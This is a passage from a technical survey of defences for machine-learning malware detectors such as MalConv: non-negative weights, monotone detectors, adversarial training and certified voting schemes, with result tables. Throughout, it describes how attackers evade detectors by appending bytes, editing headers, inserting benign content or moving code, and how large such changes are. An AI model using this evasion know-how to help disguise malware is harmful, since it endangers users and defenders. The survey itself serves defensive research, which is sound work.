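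Their own experiment also goes beyond appending. They took the source code of one malicious program, a tool for disguising malware, and compiled 2,000 variants with added code that never runs. They compared MalConv with their own detector, Mal2GCN, which doesn't read raw bytes but builds a graph of which functions call one another and describes each function by the system functions and text strings it uses. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test files and the detection rate on the 2,000 variants.

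| Training | MalConv, ordinary files | MalConv, variants | Mal2GCN, ordinary files | Mal2GCN, variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.98% | 7.15% | 97.44% | 40.05% |
| With altered files | 95.72% | 35.65% | 98.15% | 75.20% |
| Non-negative weights | 90.50% | 0.08% | 96.41% | 100% |

The non-negative MalConv did worse than the ordinary one. Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect that recompiling removed many of the byte patterns that the network used as evidence of malware. Recompiling can change bytes throughout a file even when an attacker only adds lines to the source code. Mal2GCN's representation keeps the original system calls and strings, so the same change only adds to it, and the non-negative constraint lowered accuracy by only one point.

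The 0.08% result is weaker evidence about MalConv+ than it appears, because all the variants come from a single program, and Kargarnovin and colleagues do not report whether the non-negative network detected that program before any change. The network missed about 16% of ordinary malware, so it may have missed this program too. Mal2GCN's perfect score also rests on one program, but its theoretical guarantee is more general. It covers code added inside the existing functions of any program that the detector flagged before the change.

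### Monotone detectors on other features

The one-way property is easier to achieve when a detector reads a list of features and added content can only add entries to that list. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) applied the constraint to yes-or-no features in the same year as MalConv+, then tried looser versions to regain accuracy.

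*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two general ways to build a robust detector. One uses any classifier, but only features that an attacker can hardly modify. The other uses a monotone classifier and only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease. Byte histograms usually don't qualify for the second design. If a histogram records each byte value's share of the file, adding zeros lowers the share of every other value.

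The same work proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. This is easy to see when no allowed change can turn a detector's "malicious" verdict into "benign", because the verdict is then itself a feature that an attacker can't decrease. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the transformation. The accompanying framework, ERDALT, tries to learn it together with the monotone classifier.

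Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the loss of accuracy on Android apps. Their detector, MalSets, reads text strings extracted from an app, such as the permissions it requests. A language model turns each string into a vector, a small network processes each vector separately, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each position across all the strings. Only the final layer's weights must be non-negative. The earlier layers can use weights of either sign because adding strings can't lower any of the pooled values.

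Max pooling alone did not prevent evasion. The same design with an ordinary final layer had an evasion rate of 96.5% when the attacker knew the network and could add up to 100 code fragments from benign apps. Constraining only the final layer of a network that adds up its features instead of taking the maximum left its evasion rate at 100%, because a benign feature could still cancel a malicious one before reaching that layer.

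The table compares four detectors with and without a monotone design. Every monotone version had an evasion rate of zero against all five kinds of attack tested. The F1 scores are averages over 30 months in which the researchers updated each detector monthly with 400 newly labelled apps.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0.305 | 0.236 |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.239 |
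| Network that adds up features | 0.375 | 0.131 |
| Max pooling over all strings (MalSets) | 0.481 | 0.384 |

MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 but still slightly outperformed the ordinary versions of the other three. Part of the reason is that it reads every string, while the others use a fixed list of 10,000. A monotone detector must rate a benign app at least as malicious as a piece of malware if the benign app contains everything the detector reads in the malware. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with the fixed list and only 3% with all strings. Much of the F1 lost to a monotone design may therefore come from what the detector doesn't read.

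MalConv also applies max pooling to separately processed windows of its input, so constraining only the layers after pooling should be enough to protect against added windows. Fleshman's group constrained every layer, which may have reduced accuracy unnecessarily, but neither group tested constraining only the later layers on raw bytes. Such a test would also have to account for altered headers and shifted windows, which have no counterpart when a detector reads an unordered set of strings.

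### Learning from altered files

Adversarial training leaves the weights free and changes the training data. At each step, the software searches for altered versions of some files that the current network gets wrong, then trains on both the altered and the original files:

training loss = ½ × (loss on altered files) + ½ × (loss on original files)

Adversarial training requires generating new altered files as the network changes, because files that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one. This approach is standard for images, but altering a program without breaking it is far slower than altering pixels.

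Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, made it practical for raw bytes. They started from a trained MalConv and used 278,316 Windows programs of up to five megabytes, about 80% of them for training. They covered three kinds of change:

- replacing instructions with equivalent ones, without changing the file's size
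- moving code to another place and filling the gap with instructions that have no effect
- appending optimised bytes at the end of the file, as Kreuk's group had done

They then attacked each hardened network with full knowledge of its weights, instead of reusing files that had fooled the original. The test set was 100 malicious programs that the original network had detected with high confidence. The table shows evasion rates and the detection rate on unaltered malware, both at a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate. The numbers for moved code and replaced instructions are averages over several training runs unless marked otherwise.

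| Changes used in training | Evasion: moved code | Evasion: replaced instructions | Evasion: appended bytes | Detection rate, unaltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Moved code | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Replaced instructions | 76% at best | 10% | No gain | 95.4% |
| Appended bytes | Moderate gain | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

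The best single results were 5% for moved code and 6% for replaced instructions. With only 100 test programs, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the fall from 90% to 14% is far too large to be explained that way.

Training against appended bytes reduced detection the most and still left an evasion rate of 30%. Fleshman's evasion rate was much lower, at 0.6%, but the two experiments used different data and thresholds, and MalConv+ lost nearly as much accuracy in its own test. The non-negative constraint offers no principled protection against rewritten instructions, where adversarial training worked best.

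### What carried over, and what it cost

Networks trained on files enlarged by 1% also resisted enlargements of 3% and 5% of the same type. But training on larger changes could make a network worse at detecting unaltered malware. When Lucas and colleagues trained with appended content of up to 5%, the detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%.

Training on one kind of change gave less consistent protection against other kinds. Training on moved code helped somewhat against appended bytes, perhaps because both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the network, but training on replaced instructions did not. The researchers also tested the network trained on all three changes against a mixture it had not seen, which included renaming and adding sections. It detected 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original network. Detection was also limited in Kargarnovin's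 results, where MalConv detected only 35.65% of the test files even after training on variants of the same program that supplied them.

Kargarnovin and colleagues attribute this to the many ways an attacker can change a program, since nothing limits the size, content or position of a change. Adversarial training also provides no guarantee of robustness, as some voting defences do, so a low evasion rate applies only to the attacks tested.

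Training on random changes worked much less well than training on optimised ones. Training on randomly moved code reduced the evasion rate from 90% to 78%, and training on appended random bytes reduced it from 84% to 79%. The network apparently has to be trained on content chosen to mislead it.

Finding such content takes a lot of computation. Replacing instructions in one program took an average of 4,424 seconds with the earlier software, so one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas's group stopped the search after a few rounds, removed bottlenecks in the code and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. One pass then took between one and ten days. The method also works only on unpacked 32-bit programs that a disassembler can translate into readable instructions, so more than half of the training files could not be altered.

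Greedy training, a variant that takes less computation, does not require altered files to still run. It finds the bytes that most influence the classification and replaces up to 1% of the file with misleading values. In the 2023 experiments, this lowered the evasion rates for moved code, replaced instructions and appended bytes by 26, 16 and 36 percentage points, respectively, but the detection rate on unaltered malware fell to about 86%.

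Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) returned to this shortcut in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. Comparing hardened networks usually requires a new set of altered files for each one. Using substitute measures, they could identify the most robust detector in a group with about 20–50% of the usual computation.

Ponte and colleagues compared 30 models in 2026, but none of them uses non-negative weights or adversarial training, so their benchmark can't show how networks with either defence would perform relative to the trees trained on EMBER features.

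## Can any guarantee be given against altered or inserted bytes?

A certificate covers every change of a given kind and size, whereas a low evasion rate reflects only the attacks tested. It concerns only whether the verdict stays the same, so a malicious file that the detector wrongly passes can also have a certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that are both classified correctly and certified against changes of a stated size.

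Nobody can test every altered version of a file. More than 10³⁰⁸ files lie within an edit distance of 128 bytes of any given program, according to *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023). The published schemes instead classify many partial copies of a file and count each result as a vote. A change that can affect only a few votes can't overturn a large enough lead.

### Letting the parts of a file vote

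In chunk voting, a detector cuts a file into consecutive chunks, classifies each one separately and takes the majority verdict. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea, originally a defence for images, to MalConv with a two-megabyte input.

Suppose the input consists of 64 chunks of 32,768 bytes, and an attacker overwrites 50,000 consecutive bytes. The largest number of chunks that this can touch is

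Δ = ⌈p / w⌉ + 1

where p is the number of overwritten bytes, w is the chunk size and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 50,000 / 32,768 is 1.53, which rounds up to 2, so Δ is 3. The extra 1 allows for a block that starts partway through a chunk.

In the worst case, the change flips all three chunks' votes from "malware" to "benign". Each flip removes one malware vote and adds one benign vote, so it shrinks the lead by two. The change therefore can't overturn a malware lead of more than 2Δ = 6 votes.

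| Original votes, malware to benign | Lead | After three switches | Is the malware verdict safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 to 28 | 8 | 33 to 31 | Yes |
| 35 to 29 | 6 | 32 to 32 | Only if a tie counts as malware |
| 34 to 30 | 4 | 31 to 33 | No |

Saha and colleagues count a tie as malware. The guarantee is exact because the detector can classify all 64 chunks and count the votes. It holds whatever bytes the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows all the network's weights.

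Even a unanimous vote of 64 to 0 withstands at most 32 switched votes, which corresponds to about one million overwritten bytes, just under half the input. The guarantee also depends on the changed bytes being consecutive. If ties count as malware, a lead of 36 to 28 withstands 98,304 consecutive overwritten bytes, but five single bytes in five different chunks could overturn it.

### Few large chunks or many small ones

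Saha's group compared versions with 4 to 24 chunks. Plain MalConv was 98.6% accurate on the same test files. The table's fourth column gives certified accuracy for an overwritten block no larger than one chunk. The last column gives the result of applying the formula for Δ to the group's published results, using a 250-kilobyte block in every row.

| Chunks | Chunk size | Accuracy | Certified, up to one chunk | Certified, 250 KB |
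| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

Accuracy falls as the chunks shrink, because a small chunk is less likely to contain enough malicious content for a stable vote. The rising certified accuracies in the fourth column aren't directly comparable, because each row covers a smaller change than the one above. For a fixed change of 250 kilobytes, certified accuracy rises, falls and rises again. It is so low with four chunks partly because an altered block can touch two of them, so that only a unanimous vote is safe, and even a unanimous vote can't certify a benign file when ties count as malware.

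Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, used much smaller chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes. The number of chunks varies with file size, so a 300,000-byte program has 586 chunks of 512 bytes. They trained and tested on files of up to one megabyte from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, and kept the newest files for testing. MalConv with 512-byte chunks was 96.1% accurate, compared with 97.0% for plain MalConv.

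This is surprising, since Raff and colleagues found in 2017 that averaging the verdicts on random pieces of a file didn't help. Gibert and colleagues also report that single chunks gave poor accuracy, but that voting made up for most of the loss. The two groups used different data, and Raff's group averaged several random pieces whereas chunk voting covers the whole file, either of which could have contributed to the different results.

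The table gives certified accuracy for the 512-byte version, with the size of the change as a percentage of the original file.

| Size of the change | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages amount to few bytes in a small file, though they look far better than the figures from Saha's group. For a 300,000-byte program, 10% is 30,000 bytes, well below the 80 kilobytes at which Saha's results begin. Larger chunks usually lowered certified accuracy because they leave small files with few votes. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, so switching two votes is enough to change the verdict.

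### Why insertion needs separate treatment

Inserting bytes moves everything after them, unlike overwriting. If an attacker inserts 50,000 bytes near the start of the file in the 64-chunk example, the later bytes move by one whole chunk plus 17,232 bytes. Almost every chunk then holds a different stretch of the program, and any of their votes could change. Inserting a single byte at the front has the same effect. The first version of Gibert's defence, from 2023, covered only overwritten and appended bytes, neither of which moves the rest of the file.

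The 2024 version adds a preparatory step. Before cutting the file, it pads the headers and each section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of the chunk size. A newly inserted block then occupies chunks of its own, and the other chunks keep their contents and their votes. A new chunk can add a benign vote but can't remove a malware vote, so it costs one vote of the lead instead of two. In the example, 50,000 inserted bytes fill two new chunks, and 36 to 28 becomes 36 to 30. The published condition for an inserted block is

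malware votes ≥ benign votes + Δ

This margin is one vote too small in some cases. If the inserted bytes share a chunk with original bytes, as they can at the end of an existing section, that chunk's vote may switch and reduce the lead by two votes. The total loss can then reach Δ + 1. With hundreds of chunks per file, the correction should barely change the certified accuracy.

The padding step also needs the section boundaries, so the detector depends on a file parser again. Adding a section requires a new entry in the section table, which alters a chunk in the header. The formula handles several separate changes by adding their Δ values.

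### Deleting bytes at random

RS-Del, a method from Huang's group, gives a guarantee that covers inserted bytes without using any knowledge of the file's structure. It makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte at random with the same high probability. MalConv, trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way, classifies each copy, and a vote over the resulting labels decides the file's classification.

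An attacker's edit can affect a copy's vote only if the edited byte survives the deletion. If the deletion rate is q and the attacker makes r edits, all traces of them vanish with probability qʳ. In those cases the altered file produces the same copies as the original. If a share s of the copies of the original file votes "malware", the share after the attack is therefore at least

s − (1 − qʳ)

With a deletion rate of 99.5% and 128 edits, qʳ is 0.526, so the share of copies classified as malware can fall by at most 47.4 percentage points. If that share was 98% before the change, it is at least 50.6% afterwards. Inserted bytes cause no special difficulty, because deleting them rejoins the bytes on either side. The certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, anywhere in the file.

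Solving for the number of edits that leaves the share at one half or more gives the size of the certificate:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − s) / log q⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. A file has too many possible thinned copies to classify them all, so the method classifies thousands chosen at random and calculates a cautious lower estimate of s. The certificate therefore holds at a stated confidence level, while the chunk-voting guarantee is exact.

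The table gives results on Sleipnir2, a collection from public sources on which plain MalConv had an accuracy of 98.9%. The last column is the formula's value for a unanimous vote.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 13 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
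| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, Huang's group reports a certified accuracy of 91% for 128 edits. The median certificate is 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. The typical file already gets almost the largest certificate the formula allows, so a more confident network would hardly help, and only a higher deletion rate can extend the guarantee. But at 99.9%, a 300,000-byte program shrinks to about 300 bytes, less than one filter window. Accuracy also fell more on VTFeed, a collection from VirusTotal, dropping from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

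Huang and colleagues increased the median certificate for malicious files to 582 bytes, with the same accuracy, by lowering the share of votes needed for a malware verdict. By the formula, 582 bytes corresponds to flagging a file when only about 5% of its copies vote "malware". This shrinks the certificates for benign files, which matters little because attackers rarely gain by making a benign program look malicious.

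Even a guarantee of 128 bytes would matter for signatures. Huang's group ran a commercial set of rules for YARA, a widely used signature tool, and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

Byte ablation replaces random bytes with a special symbol instead of deleting them. The remaining bytes keep their positions, so a single insertion misaligns the original and altered files, and their ablated copies no longer match. The certificate therefore covers only overwritten bytes. Even for overwritten bytes, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy than ablation at every size when both methods used the same rate.

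Voting can also work on features instead of bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (*Towards Certified Malware Detection*, 2026) randomly blank out groups of EMBER features and add noise to some of the others. Their certificate covers bounded changes to feature values, which can't be translated into a number of bytes because one added section can alter many features at once.

### Measured robustness

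A certificate describes the worst case, and detectors often do better against real attacks. Gibert and colleagues altered 500 malicious files using attacks that relied only on the detectors' outputs. The table gives detection rates for four versions of MalConv. The number in brackets is the share of files that the chunk-voting guarantee covers for that kind and size of change.

| Content changed | Plain | Byte ablation | Random deletion | Voting, 512-byte chunks |
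| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in filler | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% (95.4%) |
| 4,096 bytes before the first section | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% (96.6%) |
| Ten new sections of benign content | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% (93.4%) |
| Extra space between sections | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% (90.4%) |
| Several kinds together | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% (81.6%) |

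Chunk voting did best on every altered set, and in most rows its guaranteed minimum exceeded what the other versions achieved in practice. But the comparison with random deletion may be unfair. Gibert and colleagues write that they deleted 3% of the bytes, as in the original paper by Huang's group, but that paper tested deletion rates from 90% to 99.9%. Gibert's group may have meant that they kept 3% of the bytes. If they did delete only 3%, the formula gives a certificate of zero bytes, and they tested a much weaker defence than the one Huang proposed.

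Saha's group tested attackers with access to the weights on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. Optimised bytes at the end of the file had an evasion rate of 82.5% against plain MalConv, 10% against the four-chunk version and 1% against versions with 12 or more chunks. Extending the DOS header worked better, with rates of 98% against plain MalConv and 72% and 78% against the versions with four and eight chunks, where a few switched votes can decide the verdict. With 24 chunks, the rate was 1%.

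Huang and colleagues put no limit on the number of edits in their tests, and four of their six attacks went far beyond the certified size. RS-Del still had a lower evasion rate than plain MalConv against four of the six attacks. The rate fell by 20 percentage points for moved code.

### Why the guaranteed models lost in EXE-Bench

In the 2026 benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, each of these defences made MalConv less robust. The benchmark covered random deletion, byte ablation and four kinds of chunk voting, which differ in how they choose the size and position of the chunks. The table gives the robustness scores.

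| Network | Plain | Chunk voting | Random deletion | Byte ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The defences mostly helped the two networks that were already weak and hurt the other two. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the benign content added in some attacks is responsible, because each vote comes from a small view of the file and many of these views then contain bytes from legitimate programs, which sways the majority vote.

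For example, a 300,000-byte program fills 10 chunks of 32,768 bytes. If an attacker adds a megabyte of benign sections, the file gains about 31 more. Even if the network classified every chunk correctly, the vote would be 10 for malware and 31 against, and the detector would label the file benign. Plain MalConv is more likely to detect the file, because max pooling keeps the malicious evidence however much content surrounds it. Chunk voting behaves more like average pooling, where added content dilutes the evidence.

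This also explains much of the conflict with the results from Gibert's group, who capped the added benign content relative to each file's size. EXE-Bench had no such cap, and some files gained megabytes. Its robustness score depends mostly on detection at these large sizes, where the certificates no longer apply. Bias against the method is unlikely, since Gibert is also joint first author of the benchmark.

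The models with guarantees may be even less robust than their scores indicate, because Ponte and colleagues tested them only on files altered to fool other models, and such files often fail to fool a second network. The benchmark also omits certified accuracy, because estimating it for random deletion would take about 4,000 copies of each file.

Some robustness scores also mean little because a detector that flags nearly every file will flag most altered malware too. BBDnn with byte ablation has a robustness of 0.62, but its F1 on unaltered files is only 0.67, lower than the roughly 0.70 that flagging every file in the test set would give.

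Most versions of chunk voting with a fixed chunk size or a fixed number of chunks ran slightly faster than the plain networks, because each chunk is small. Random deletion and ablation are slower because they classify 100 copies of each file. For MalConv, their speed scores of 0.19 and 0.09 correspond to about 1.7 and 2.4 seconds per file, compared with 0.02 seconds for the plain network.

### Masking instead of outvoting

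Gibert and Manya (2025), in *ByteShield*, describe a defence that masks one continuous region of a file with padding symbols, whose vectors are zero, and moves the mask along the file in steps. MalConv classifies each masked copy, and the file counts as malware if the number of copies classified as malicious reaches a threshold, which need not be a majority. A mask covering 50% of the file and moving in steps of 1% produces 50 copies, for which Gibert and Manya prefer a threshold of two or three.

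If the attacker's content forms one block, at least one position of the mask should hide it completely, so the network classifies that copy without it. Disagreement among the copies suggests malware, by the same asymmetry that justifies Huang's adjusted vote, so a low threshold is enough.

The argument holds strictly only if the mask is at least as large as the added block and is placed at every byte position. For a one-megabyte file, that would take about 500,000 copies. Attackers can also spread their content over several places so that no single mask covers it all. Gibert and Manya therefore don't offer a formal certificate. Even under ideal conditions, the argument shows only that one copy is unaffected by the added bytes. The network may still classify that copy as benign, for example because the mask hides the malicious part too.

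The experiments used EMBER 2017 for training and testing. On unaltered files, the version with a 50% mask, 1% steps and a threshold of two had an F1 of 0.986, the same as plain MalConv. Random deletion reached 0.963 and chunk voting 0.934 to 0.962. Training on masked files was essential to keep false positives low. Applying a 50% mask to an ordinary MalConv and flagging any file with at least one masked copy classified as malicious gave a false positive rate of 15.2%, compared with 2.4% after masked training.

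Gibert and Manya tested robustness by inserting optimised benign content into 500 malicious files. The insertions were 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the original file size and went at the end, before the first section, in the space after existing sections or in up to five new sections. Plain MalConv's detection rate dropped from 98% to around 20% with the smallest insertions and approached zero as they grew. Chunk voting withstood small insertions, but its detection rate fell almost to zero at 100%, as expected from its certificate. ByteShield did best, even when the content was in several places. It was strongest with masks of 40% or 50% and noticeably weaker with masks of 10% or 20%. Gibert and Manya explain ByteShield's results by noting that some parts of the added content matter more than others, so hiding the important ones can be enough.

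Tests support the claim that ByteShield resists large insertions up to 100% of the original file's size, which is also the limit of its design. Content as large as the original makes up half of the new file, so a 50% mask can just cover it. With a threshold of two, a second masked copy must also look malicious while a strip of the added content is visible. The mask can't fully cover larger insertions, and the tests didn't include them.

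Gibert and Manya used BODMAS to test how well the detectors trained on EMBER held up on newer, unaltered files, so these results don't measure robustness to inserted bytes. Averaged over 13 months, ByteShield's F1 was 0.927, against 0.916 for plain MalConv, 0.896 for random deletion and at most 0.869 for chunk voting.

On a machine with a graphics processor, ByteShield took 0.023 seconds per file with 50 copies and 0.006 seconds with ten. Plain MalConv took 0.002 seconds, and random deletion took 0.19 seconds.

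### Guaranteed sizes and attack sizes

The table compares the certificates with changes that have fooled byte-level detectors in earlier studies. It assumes a 300,000-byte program, which has 586 votes under Gibert's scheme with 512-byte chunks. The last column gives the lead that the published conditions require, ignoring any header changes that accompany the attack.

| Content changed | Amount | Within a 137-byte deletion certificate? | Lead needed in chunk voting |
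| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unused bytes in the DOS header | 58 bytes | Yes | 4 votes |
| Insertion before the first section | 4,096 bytes | No, 30 times too large | 9 votes |
| Optimised bytes at the end | 10,000 bytes | No, 73 times too large | 21 votes |
| Content from benign programs | 511,000 bytes | No, about 3,700 times too large | 1,000 votes, which is impossible |

The guarantee from random deletion covers the 58-byte header change that fooled EMBER's MalConv in 87% of cases, but none of the larger changes. The guarantee from chunk voting covers thousands of bytes if they form one block. It offers little against replaced instructions, because 586 changed bytes spread evenly through the program could fall in every chunk.

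No chunk-voting certificate can cover an insertion as large as the original program. More than half of the malicious files in Suciu's sample were smaller than half a megabyte, so no such certificate could cover them if an attacker inserted half a megabyte of benign content.
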